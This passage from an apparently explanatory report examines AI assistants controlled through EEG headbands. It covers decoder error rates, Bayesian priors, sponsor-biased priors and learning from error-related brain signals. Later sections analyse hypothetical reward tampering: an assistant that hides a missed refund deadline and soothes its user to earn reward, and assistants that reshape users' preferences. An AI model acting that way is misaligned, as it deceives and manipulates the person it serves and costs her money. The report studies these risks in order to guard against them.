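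The result also does not show how often the lock would open by mistake in daily use. Only 40 trials tested whether it stayed shut, and it would take about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that it opens by mistake less than once in a thousand times. The language model was also trained on text in which half the sentences began with the phrase, which matched the test but not daily life. If a user imagines the phrase a few dozen times among thousands of other sentences, software set to a frequency of one half will detect it too readily. Setting a lower frequency would reduce false unlocking but make the system miss the phrase more often when the user means it.

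The lock also works only on the output. The software goes on decoding everything and suppresses the text until it finds the phrase.

### Shared control

In shared control, software combines the decoder's output with other information and does part of the job itself. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a range of such systems, from devices that only give the user sensor readings to semi-autonomous ones in which a single detected mental state may set off a complete pre-programmed action. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes research in which greater autonomy reduced users' workload without loss of accuracy. But according to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, users of full-takeover systems preferred to have more control, even though the automation outperformed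 them.

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested two AI copilots in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). All four participants wore EEG caps. Three had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

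In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. The copilot, trained by trial and error, inferred the intended target from the decoder's output and the positions of the cursor and targets, then nudged the cursor toward it. This doubled the success rate of the unimpaired participants and roughly quadrupled that of the paralysed participant, according to This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025).

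In the second task, participants used a robotic arm to pick up a block and put it on a marked spot. A camera-based copilot located the blocks and the spots. The study's supplement gives these counts of successful trials:

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
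| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version with four blocks, the paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

These gains are large but come from very few people. The researchers tested two other volunteers with paraplegia for a day and did not continue, because the volunteers' EEG did not change enough when they tried to move their legs. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study included a single patient and that the tasks did not simulate daily life.

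The tasks also made guessing easy. With the copilot on, the arm automatically grasped a block once it came within 2.54 cm of the block's centre. Neighbouring blocks stood 12 to 14 cm apart, so the nearest block was usually the right one. Even so, the arm once picked up a wrong block with an earlier version of the software. Ana's unanswered e-mails are much harder to tell apart than those blocks, and no experimenter has recorded which one she meant to open.

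### How a guess can outweigh a signal

Bayes' rule describes how a system should combine what it reads with what it already believes:

P(goal | signal) ∝ P(signal | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the signal. The first factor on the right, which the decoder supplies, is how likely that signal would be if the user had that goal. The second factor is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the system multiplies the two factors for each goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

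Suppose Ana needs a taxi and can use her headband to choose firm A or firm B. The decoder returns a signal that is twice as likely if she wants A as if she wants B. But she took B on four of her last five trips, so the assistant's prior is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Weighting the priors by the signal gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, or probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A system that chooses in proportion to these probabilities books B two-thirds of the time, and one that always picks the more likely goal books B every time, even though the neural signal favoured A.

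This is not necessarily a fault. If the prior is accurate, she will want B in two out of three such cases, and an assistant that ignored her habits would get her choice wrong more often. A clearer signal, favouring A by 9 to 1, would outweigh the prior and raise the probability of A to 69%.

The same arithmetic explains the 58 false activations. "No command" is also a possible goal, and with 40 commands in 57,600 seconds, its prior odds are about 1,440 to 1. The decoder reports a command in 95% of the seconds that contain one and 0.1% of those that do not, so a report is 950 times as likely in a second with a command as in one without. That is not enough to outweigh the prior odds, so only about 40% of reported commands are genuine.

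### Where a sponsor could enter

Now suppose Ana has used the two firms equally often. An accurate prior is then 1 to 1, and the same signal gives A a probability of 2/3. If firm B pays the assistant's maker to set the prior at 4 to 1 in its favour, B gets 2/3 instead. The sponsor has not touched the headband or the decoder, so testing only the decoder would not reveal the bias. The assistant might even record the result as "inferred user intent: firm B, 67%".

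The commission on Bob's dishwasher worked by changing how much the agent valued each option. A sponsored prior changes what the assistant believes its user has chosen, so it can present the sponsor's option as her own decision. This works best when the signal is weak. If the signal favors her real choice by 2 to 1, any prior that favors the sponsor's option by more than 2 to 1 is enough to override it, while overriding a signal of 20 to 1 would take a much cruder distortion. The easiest users to exploit this way are therefore those with the noisiest sensors or the least control over their signals.

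A prior can favor B even if nobody sets it that way deliberately. The maker may have learned it from customers who saw B's advertisements, or the language model's prompt may contain B's marketing text. An option that the assistant leaves off the list has a prior of zero, so the assistant can't infer it from any signal. Mistakes can also reinforce the prior. If the assistant counts every trip with B as Ana's choice, ten more trips with B turn a record of four in five into fourteen in fifteen. The assistant should therefore learn its prior only from choices that she made or confirmed deliberately, and include "none of these" on every list.

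### Swapping the signal

*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find out whether the user's brain signal or the system's guess determines the target. The researchers used recordings from monkeys' motor cortex to direct a simulated robot arm. Their system reads a short stretch of brain activity once to identify the goal, and a trained policy then carries out the whole grasp using camera images. Such a policy could appear to follow the brain signal while choosing an object from the images alone. To prevent this, the researchers placed three cubes on the table and trained the policy on every layout three times, with each cube as the target once, so that guessing from the scene alone would be right only a third of the time.

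The researchers then kept the scene the same but substituted a neural recording from a monkey aiming for a different goal, and the robot's behaviour changed. When the policy received the full pattern of neural activity instead of a single decoded direction, the robot completed 81% of its grasps in 132 new scenes, up from 69%.

A builder could run the same test on Ana's taxi booking by replaying the choice with a recorded signal for A, then with one for B, while keeping everything else constant. If the assistant books B both times, her signal isn't determining the choice. This would happen if the prior favored B by 4 to 1 and each signal favored its option by 2 to 1. The test shows when the prior needs checking, but not whether it is justified.

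If the system reads a goal only once, a mistake in that reading persists through the whole action. In some of the experiments, the system read the goal before the monkey received the cue to move. A system that acts this early takes away a person's chance to drop a plan before carrying it out.

### Agents as partners

Chen and colleagues propose moving from brain-computer interfaces to "brain-agent collaboration", in which an AI agent works as an active partner instead of just processing signals. The agent would infer what the user is trying to do, adapt to them over time and take on more of the task. This is attractive because a user who can send only a few clear signals a minute needs each one to achieve a lot.

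Chen and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. Language models invent plausible details, so the user has to supervise the agent constantly and correct it through the same narrow channel that made the agent necessary. They reply that models are becoming better grounded in facts, that agents can state how confident they are and ask when unsure, and that the system can learn from users' corrections.

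Those replies hold for some users more than others. Ana can answer a clarifying question with a tap on her phone, but a paralysed user may need most of a minute. Learning from corrections works only if the user makes them, because a mistake the user was too tired to fix looks just like one the user approved of. Stated confidence is useful only if its source is clear. For example, an assistant with a prior of 99 to 1 for firm B will still give B a probability of 98% after a signal that favours A by 2 to 1. The proposal is a position paper, so it reports no trial in which users did better with a partner than with a plainer tool.

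### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost in speed and effort | If the user cannot speak or move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock phrase | Stray signals while the system is locked | A phrase before each command or session | Inner speech can work, but a missed phrase shuts the user out |
| Confirmation | Wrong commands and wrong guesses | Seconds or more per action | The answer may have to travel through the same noisy channel |
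| Confidence threshold | Actions with weak support | Nothing when the signal is clear, repeated attempts when it is not | Users with poor signals have to repeat themselves most |
| Undo | Lasting harm from mistakes that are reversible | A short delay before an action becomes final | The user must notice in time and be able to trigger it |
| Log of decoded and guessed content | Disputes about who decided | Reading time afterwards | A carer may have to help, and so sees private material |

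Peracha and colleagues followed T15, whose experience suggests how long confirming and correcting can take. At first he had to repeat a whole sentence if one word was wrong, which proved impractical. Later versions offered alternative sentences and then alternative words. Picking another sentence took him 18 seconds on average and correcting individual words took 46, but he needed word-by-word correction for 91% of the sentences he fixed. The first version of the screen had taken only 19 seconds per sentence, but just 40% came out fully correct. At the final version's average of 62 seconds, correcting twenty instructions a day would take over 20 minutes. In conversation he could also mark a sentence "mostly correct" and move on, which is fine for casual talk but risky for an instruction to an agent.

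He worked the correction screen with his eyes, so a failure of the speech decoder was unlikely to also cause a mistaken approval. This separation is worth copying, but people who lose control of their eyes cannot use eye control as the second channel.

Nguyen and Mayer propose a lighter kind of confirmation. When the cleaning robot detects that its owner has noticed a spill, it gives a small cue, such as a soft chime, and reads her EEG again for agreement, refusal or doubt. It acts only on agreement. They plan to study people's responses while a human operator secretly makes the robot's decisions, but they have not reported any results. If the first stage made 58 false proposals a day and the second mistook 5% of them for agreement, Ana would still get about three unwanted actions a day, as well as 58 chimes. Her reaction to a chime is also involuntary, like an error-related potential after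 a mistake. An involuntary reaction may be enough to authorise wiping a floor, but under her specification it cannot authorise a purchase.

A confidence threshold has to apply to the signal as well as to the final probability. Otherwise, a prior of 99 to 1 passes a 95% threshold by itself. The assistant could act only when the chosen option is probable overall and the signal does not point the other way, and ask the user otherwise.

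The log has to keep the decoder's evidence separate from the assistant's prior. For the taxi, it would record that the decoder favoured A by 2 to 1, that the prior favoured B by 4 to 1, and which trips the prior came from. This is harder for text because a language model has already helped turn the decoded sounds into words, but a system can still mark the words that the signal supported only weakly. This matters most for people who have no other way to speak, since others will treat the system's output as their words.

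Thresholds should also differ between actions. If acting correctly brings a benefit b and acting wrongly does harm h, the system should act when the probability that the user intended the action exceeds h/(b + h). If a mistaken purchase does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 95%. For a call to a carer, the ratio may be reversed, which would make the threshold 5%. Calls near that threshold will mostly be false alarms, and if they wear the carer out, h increases and the threshold should too. Ana could accept 95% for everything, because she can always pick up her phone. For T17, who can move only his eyes, a missed call for help may be the most harmful mistake the system can make.

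## Learning the user's goals from brain responses

Ana will never type out most of what she wants, and she will let many small mistakes pass because correcting them takes longer than putting up with them. Her brain may still react to those mistakes, and if the headband picks up the reaction, the assistant can use it as feedback to try to improve. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have mostly used the error-related potential (ErrP) for this because it follows a perceived mistake within a fraction of a second and requires no effort from the person.

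### From a reaction to a reward

Suppose the assistant moves one of Ana's meetings to fit in a dentist's appointment and shows her the new calendar. It can learn from her reaction in five steps.

1. The headband records her EEG for a second or two after she sees the change.
2. Software cleans the signal.
3. A decoder, trained on recordings of people watching right and wrong actions, estimates the probability that the signal contains an ErrP.
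4. A formula converts this probability into a reward, which is negative if an ErrP is more likely than not.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, so that actions with a negative reward become less likely.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combine the reaction with the ordinary reward for the task like this:

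r_total(t) = r_task(t) + α × r_brain(t), where r_brain(t) = 0.5 − p(t)

Here t numbers the agent's steps, and r_total(t) is the reward it learns from at step t. The task reward, r_task(t), comes from the task itself, so a robot arm might earn points for delivering an object and lose points for hitting an obstacle. The decoder outputs p(t), the probability that the person saw the latest action as a mistake, and r_brain(t) is the feedback computed from it. The positive weight α sets how much this feedback counts. If p is 0.8 for the moved meeting, the feedback is −0.3, and with α at 0.3 the assistant loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 points. If p is 0.5, the feedback is zero and doesn't change the reward.

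An action that provokes no reaction earns up to half of α. If idle moments count as steps, an assistant can collect a small, steady reward by doing as little as possible. In robotics, the task reward counteracts this, because anyone can check whether the arm delivered the object. Ana's assistant has no such measure for most of its work. Whether it was right to move the meeting depends on what she wanted, which is what it is trying to learn.

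### Five observers and three games

Early experiments with ErrP feedback used very small problems. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to three simple computer games, in which an agent steered a cursor to a target, caught a falling egg or found its way through a maze. Five people wearing EEG caps watched in silence while the agent made a move every 1.5 seconds.

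The researchers scored their decoders on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of right moves from wrong ones and 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.89 for the maze, 0.83 for the egg game and 0.77 for the cursor game. A decoder trained only on the egg game scored 0.81 on the maze, but one trained on the cursor game scored only 0.69. An assistant needs some transfer of this kind because nobody can record Ana's reactions to every type of errand in advance.

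In the simplest version, the agent lost points whenever the decoder found an ErrP, which took about 2,000 reactions from each observer. In another version, the observers watched up to 20 sample games beforehand, and the researchers built a reward function from their reactions to use in place of the observer during training. This needed only about 500 reactions per person, and the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain feedback. Because some of the decoded reactions were wrong, the researchers also halved the learned reward's weight about every 55 games. They could phase it out because the agent still learned from the game whether it had won.

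Xu and colleagues argue that ErrPs are better than asking people to press buttons. In their comparison, people who labelled the maze agent's moves by hand at the same pace caught only 53% of the wrong ones, even after the researchers excluded those who responded least. But the button-pressers were anonymous online workers, so the difference may partly reflect how much attention they paid. Ana's assistant also acts less often than every 1.5 seconds, so she usually has time to tap "wrong".

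*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) uses a model as a stand-in for measured brain responses. The model learns to predict people's responses from images of the road, and its predictions become part of the reward for a simulated driver. The system then needs no EEG while driving and does not have to wait for an ErrP, which comes only after a mistake. A similar model could stop Ana's assistant from sending a bad e-mail, whereas a measured ErrP could only prompt the assistant to apologize afterward. However, the model would be guessing how Ana would react, and its guesses would be least reliable in situations unlike any she had reacted to before.

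### A robot arm and replayed recordings

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (July 2025), Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated robot arm to carry a can past four obstacles to a marked spot. When rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, the arm still failed every time in the last third of training. It succeeded in 54% of attempts when the researchers added hand-written guidance towards a good path, and in 39% when decoded ErrPs replaced that guidance. Most of the twelve participants' decoders were right 70 to 90% of the time, but a few did barely better than chance. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (December 2025), presents the same results, so it does not count as a second experiment.

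The study by Kim, Shin and Jang followed in November. It used a similar task and varied the weight α.

| Weight α | Success rate (average ± spread) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain feedback | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues think the strong feedback made it overcautious, and suggest that this could be useful where mistakes are dangerous. An assistant with the same problem would avoid annoying Ana, but mainly because it would leave her errands undone.

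The spreads are very wide. Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, so a spread of 0.45 around an average of 0.37 means that in most cases the arm succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. With results this uneven, the best of five weights will look good partly by luck. Collisions also rose at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, although the paper concludes that moderate weights reduced them. A further test provides better evidence. The researchers used a weight of 0.3 with each of the twelve decoders, and learning sped up for nearly all of them.

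The best weight also seems to depend on the set-up. In the July study, the best of three weights was 0.7, but in the November study even 0.5 did worse than no feedback. The two studies used different formulas to turn the ErrP probability into a reward and trained the arm for different lengths of time, so a builder can't assume that either weight will suit another set-up.

A more basic problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, the researchers replayed EEG from a public dataset, recorded while twelve people watched a real robot. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched these recordings to the simulated arm's movements. If they chose error recordings for bad movements, their software had already identified those movements as bad, and the EEG only added realistic noise. The studies therefore suggest that a learning algorithm can work despite an unreliable decoder,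 but they don't show that a person's reactions can teach a robot something its programmers didn't already know.

### Testing with the wrong brain data

An extra reward can change how an agent explores even if the reward carries no information. A fair test therefore needs a control condition with meaningless feedback, and neither robot study reports one.

*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) shows why such a control is useful. After each training trial, participants saw their "engagement" on a display. One group saw values computed from their own EEG, and the other saw random values on an identical display. The average angular error fell by 7.2 degrees in the first group and 6.9 degrees in the second, so practice is the most likely explanation for the improvement. Without the random group, the improvement would have appeared to come from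 the EEG feedback. The same reasoning applies when the learner is a machine that improves during training.

*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) applies a similar check to individual decisions. It measures how much adding EEG improves or worsens each prediction, and whether the improvement depends on using the EEG recorded at that moment. Checking individual decisions is important because EEG can help on average and still make some decisions worse.

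A builder could test Ana's assistant by having three versions draft actions for her approval. One would ignore her brain responses, one would learn from them, and one would learn from the same responses shuffled among different actions. Ana would judge a sample of drafts without knowing which version wrote each one. If the version that learned from her real responses did no better than the one that learned from shuffled responses, she could stop wearing the headband.

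### Wrong goal or wrong method

An ErrP can indicate that something went wrong, but not what. If Ana reacts badly to a restaurant booking, she may not want to eat out at all, or she may have wanted the assistant to check the time with her friend first. Neural Value Alignment, a method published in August 2026 by researchers from the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia, tries to distinguish these cases.

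The method relies on two kinds of surprise. A reward prediction error occurs when an outcome is better or worse than a person expected. A state prediction error occurs when events take an unexpected course, whether or not the outcome is worse. According to KAIST, the researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks. They found one pattern of brain responses when the system pursued the wrong goal, another when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way, and a third when it pursued the wrong goal in an unexpected way.

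The researchers trained a decoder to recognise these patterns and designed an agent that responds to each one differently. After a state prediction error, the agent keeps the goal and changes its method. After a reward prediction error, it re-estimates what the person wants. In simulation, an agent that used both signals adapted faster than agents that used only one or relied on the person's behaviour, including when the goal changed suddenly. These results do not show that a person wearing EEG can steer a real assistant this way. The university's announcement does not include the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy.

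The distinction would be useful to Ana because the two mistakes need different corrections, but it is much easier to draw in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what the goal is. In ordinary life, an outcome can disappoint her even if the assistant understood her. If the only free table is at ten o'clock, the assistant could take her reward prediction error to mean that she doesn't want dinner.

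Such signals may also be more informative for some people than for others. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used brain scans from a learning game to predict which choice would follow the best strategy. Predictions from reward-related activity were right about 63% of the time for participants who mostly followed that strategy, but 53% for those who strayed from it, compared with 50% for guessing. This is discouraging because brain signals would be most useful to an assistant when the user's behaviour is a poor guide to their goals.

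In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes training foundation models, the large models behind today's assistants, partly on human brain data. Developers now tune these models with people's ratings of their answers. Donoso would add signals from brain regions that process value, and would use other brain recordings to improve the models' step-by-step reasoning. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiment. He acknowledges that brain data are noisy, differ between individuals and are hard to trace to a single mental process. He also argues that some brain responses are more objective than ratings because they are automatic. Automatic responses may be harder to fake, but they are not necessarily a better guide to what someone values.

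### What one flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of the assistant's actions are wrong and that the decoder flags an action whenever it detects an ErrP. It flags 80% of the wrong actions (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the right actions unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 actions, 100 are wrong, and the decoder flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 right actions. Only 80 of the 260 flags, or 31%, mark a real error.

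A second flag for the same action adds more evidence of an error if it is independent of the first. In that case, the decoder would flag 64 of the 100 wrong actions twice (80% of 80%) and 36 of the 900 right ones (20% of 20%), so 64% of the actions flagged twice would be real errors.

As with false commands, whatever caused the first flag will often cause the second. The calendar may flash red whenever a meeting moves, which makes Ana blink, or an electrode may be loose all morning. Xu and colleagues found that their decoder's accuracy on wrong moves varied far more from move to move than from person to person. They had few recordings of each move, so some of that variation must be chance, but the result suggests that certain actions will repeatedly cause decoding errors.

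Suppose that half of the 180 false flags come from 90 harmless actions that the decoder flags every time. It flags the remaining 810 correct actions one time in nine, so it flags 10 of them twice. That makes 100 false double flags against 64 real ones, and the chance that a double flag marks a real error drops from 64% to 39%. Real mistakes can also be harder to detect the second time, because they no longer surprise Ana.

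Robot arms can learn from poor decoders because random errors average out over more than 100,000 steps. If each flag subtracts half a point and each unflagged action adds half a point, right actions average +0.3 and wrong ones −0.3, and the difference becomes clear after enough repetitions. But repetition doesn't correct the errors on the 90 harmless actions that always trigger a flag. Ana's assistant also might take only 40 actions a day, many of which it will never repeat.

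On such a day the assistant would receive about ten flags, of which about three would mark actual mistakes. If it changed its behaviour after every flag, it would mostly unlearn things it had done right. It would do better to list the flagged actions in the evening and let Ana mark the ones that were wrong. She would then find about three of the day's four mistakes by checking ten actions instead of forty. This also follows her specification, which allows a reaction to prompt a question but never to count as consent.

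### Surprise, wanting, liking and endorsing

Even with a perfect decoder, the assistant would learn only that Ana had a certain response, and the same response can accompany very different judgements. Ana can be surprised without disapproving. If the assistant finds her a train ticket at half the usual fare, she may react as though the price were a mistake and then be delighted. If it makes the same irritating choice every morning, she will come to expect it, and her ErrP may fade while she stays annoyed.

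The assistant may also connect a reaction with the wrong event. People can see a robot turn the wrong way at a definite moment, but Ana may notice the wrong date in a draft only when she reaches the third paragraph. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) notes that when people watch passively, the moment they become aware of an error is not tied to the event. The researchers had participants press a button when they noticed an error, and aligned the EEG with the press. This helps in an experiment, but a user who presses a button has already given the feedback. Builders who train a decoder on these recordings also need to check that it has not just learned to detect the brain activity involved in pressing a button.

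Reward signals are ambiguous in a different way. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly separate brain systems. In his experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still showed facial signs of pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Addiction can do the opposite, leaving a person craving a drug they no longer enjoy much. A burst of reward-related activity when Ana sees the espresso machine could therefore reflect a pull towards buying it, even if she would get little pleasure from owning it.

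A person can want or like something without endorsing it. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) suggests dividing human values into internal reward systems, many of them shared with other animals, and the products of deliberation and culture. Ana's goal of one cup of coffee a day came from deliberation. When the assistant buys the small bag, she may briefly feel disappointed, and the decoder may detect this correctly. If the assistant learns from that reaction, it will gradually go back to buying the kilo, against the goal she endorsed.

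A builder can reduce this risk by letting Ana's reactions teach the assistant how she likes things done, such as which shop to use or how formal a reply should be, but not change the goal she set. Even then, an assistant rewarded for her reactions can learn to influence them instead of improving its work.

### Calibration and drift

Ana can start using her headband immediately with a decoder trained on other people, but that decoder may not work well for her. In the maze experiment, average accuracy on wrong moves ranged from 60% for one person to 80% for others. The assistant therefore needs a calibration session before it learns anything from her reactions. It could show her a practice inbox with planted mistakes, ask her to mark each action as right or wrong, and compare her answers with the decoder's output. Even 50 planted mistakes would give only a rough estimate of the decoder's sensitivity.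 If it caught 40 of them, its sensitivity would probably be between 67% and 89%.

Planted mistakes can also make the decoder overestimate the chance that an action was wrong. To save time, a builder might make half of the practice actions wrong, although only a tenth are wrong in daily use. If a reaction is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, a decoder calibrated on that session might put the chance of a mistake at 80%, when in daily use it is only 31%. The reward formula would then give −0.3 instead of about +0.19, and the assistant would learn to avoid actions that were probably right. Builders have to correct the probabilities for how often the assistant is wrong in daily use, and update the correction as the assistant improves.

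Calibration also goes out of date. The headband sits differently from day to day, electrodes wear out, and Ana's responses change as she gets tired or used to the assistant. If the decoder's specificity slipped from 80% to 70%, the share of flags that marked real errors would fall from 31% to 23%. A drop in the number of flags would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the assistant had improved, that Ana had stopped being surprised by its mistakes, or that an electrode had come loose.

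In their July study, Kim and colleagues kept each decoder fixed during training and suggested updating it occasionally as a person's responses change. Like the assistant's prior, the decoder should learn only from what Ana has confirmed, not from its own guesses. Ana should also judge some actions the decoder did not flag, because reviewing only flagged actions would never reveal the mistakes it missed. If she marked 20 randomly chosen actions a week and 10% were wrong, collecting 50 real mistakes would take about six months. Most builders will therefore also need further calibration sessions, and should stop the assistant from learning from her reactions if a session goes badly.

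### Asking Ana directly

Judging individual actions shows whether the decoder reads Ana correctly, but not whether the assistant serves her better overall. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) offers a questionnaire to measure this. Its Perceived Value Alignment Scale has 13 statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight concern whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user, for example "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five concern whether its behaviour fits what the user wants, for example "led me away from what I wanted". These five are all worded negatively, so the scoring subtracts each answer from 6.

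Each part gets an average score, and the overall score is the average of the two. If Ana's assistant scored 4.2 for understanding and 2.6 for behaviour, the overall score would be 3.4. The builder would learn more from the separate scores, which would show that she felt understood but often disliked what the assistant did. An assistant that responds smoothly to her moods could easily get scores like these.

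The researchers started with 1,429 questions from earlier studies and had experts rate the most promising ones. About 600 people then used the remaining questions to judge scenarios such as a household robot or a photo editor. In a later test, some participants saw a travel agent plan a trip to London, England, and others saw it mistakenly choose London, Ontario. Another comparison used a self-driving car that made either a careful or a risky left turn. Scores for behaviour differed clearly in both comparisons, while scores for understanding differed less, especially for the car.

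The scale has no norms, so a score of 3.4 is neither good nor bad on its own. Ana's builder could compare her scores before and after the assistant starts learning from the headband, or between versions that use real and shuffled reactions. A six-item version would be quicker to complete, but the researchers tested it on the same data they used to create it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from British and American participants who watched videos or read short texts, and nobody in these studies rated an assistant they had used for months.

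Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could also try the scale as a training signal, but warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn only to appear understanding. They recommend pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression. Ana needs such measures too, because she can rate only what she sees. If the assistant hid a cheaper fare from her, she might have no ErrP and give the assistant full marks.

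## Keeping the assistant from shaping the user it learns from

An assistant rewarded for Ana's reactions can increase its reward by running her affairs well, or by telling her whatever makes her react well even while her affairs go wrong. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two methods, so the learning algorithm will settle on whichever produces more reward or is easier to find.

### Two paths to the same reward

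On the first path, the assistant's action changes something in the world, Ana notices the result, and her brain responds. The assistant files her expense claim, the money arrives, and she is pleased. On the second path, the action changes her response directly. The assistant tells her that everything is in order, and she is just as pleased, although nobody has filed the claim.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. It diagrams the possible routes with arrows from the agent's decisions through events in the world to the reward. An event on one of these routes can become an instrumental goal, something the agent brings about as a means to reward, only if the agent can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Ana's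 mood can meet both conditions.

One of their examples is a grid on which an agent earns points for diamonds in a goal area. The agent can push real diamonds there, or it can visit a square that adds fake diamonds to its camera view. It scores highest by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The reward function still works as designed, but its input is false. A soothing message can make Ana's brain response misleading in the same way, so that it carries no information about whether the claim was submitted.

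An agent can also tamper with the reward function itself, including the feedback that trains it. Suppose the assistant uses a month of Ana's reactions to build a model of what she values. If its flattery affected her mood and therefore those reactions, the model will be wrong about her values even after the mood passes.

Everitt and colleagues point out that such a diagram can only rule an incentive out. An arrow from the assistant's messages to Ana's response shows that the assistant could influence her response, but whether it does depends on what earns it reward. They leave open how clever an agent would have to be to act on such an incentive. An assistant that learns by trial and error may not need to understand Ana's mind, because messages that happen to please her will become more frequent.

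### A missed deadline

Suppose Ana missed Monday's deadline for reclaiming $600 of travel costs, but the office accepts late claims until Friday. The assistant again earns 0.5 − p for each reaction, where p is now the probability of any bad reaction, not just an ErrP.

| What the assistant does | First reaction | Later reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her about the deadline, and she files late | p = 0.8, reward −0.3 | The refund arrives: p = 0.2, reward +0.3 | 0.0 |
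| Tells her she is on top of things and should rest | p = 0.2, reward +0.3 | She finds out: p = 0.9, reward −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Does the same, then comforts her when she finds out | p = 0.2, reward +0.3 | She finds out: p = 0.6, reward −0.1 | +0.2 |

If only Ana's first reaction counts, soothing her scores 0.6 points more than telling her about the loss. If her later reaction counts too, telling her is the better choice only if she is likely to find out anyway. If she discovers the loss with probability q, soothing her scores 0.3 − 0.4q on average, which is more than zero whenever q is below 75%.

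The third strategy earns the assistant reward even if Ana always finds out, because the assistant has learned to soften the discovery, perhaps by telling her that the office rejects most late claims anyway. Ana loses $600 under both soothing strategies. A more accurate headband would not have helped her, because she really was calmer and the decoder read that correctly every time.

### When her preferences change too

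In that example only Ana's mood changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) deals with the harder case in which the assistant changes what its user wants. An invented user, Alice, asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health, which raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits would. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. The assistant has done well by her final preferences, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

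Standard reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ. A system that maximises reactions as they happen, as many recommendation systems do with clicks, is then maximising

U = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, θ_t is the person's state of mind, and s_{t+1} is the situation that follows. The system's actions can change θ, and with it the standard used to judge its later actions.

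In a toy example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first one loses the system 100 points because Bob dislikes them, but it also makes him like them, so each later one earns 100. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified setting with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

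Making the assistant plan less far ahead does not reliably help. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and a system that ignores the future will not factor in that loss. Sticking to the user's original preferences can also fail. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

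Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count. Applied to Ana, they look like this:

| Who judges the assistant's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
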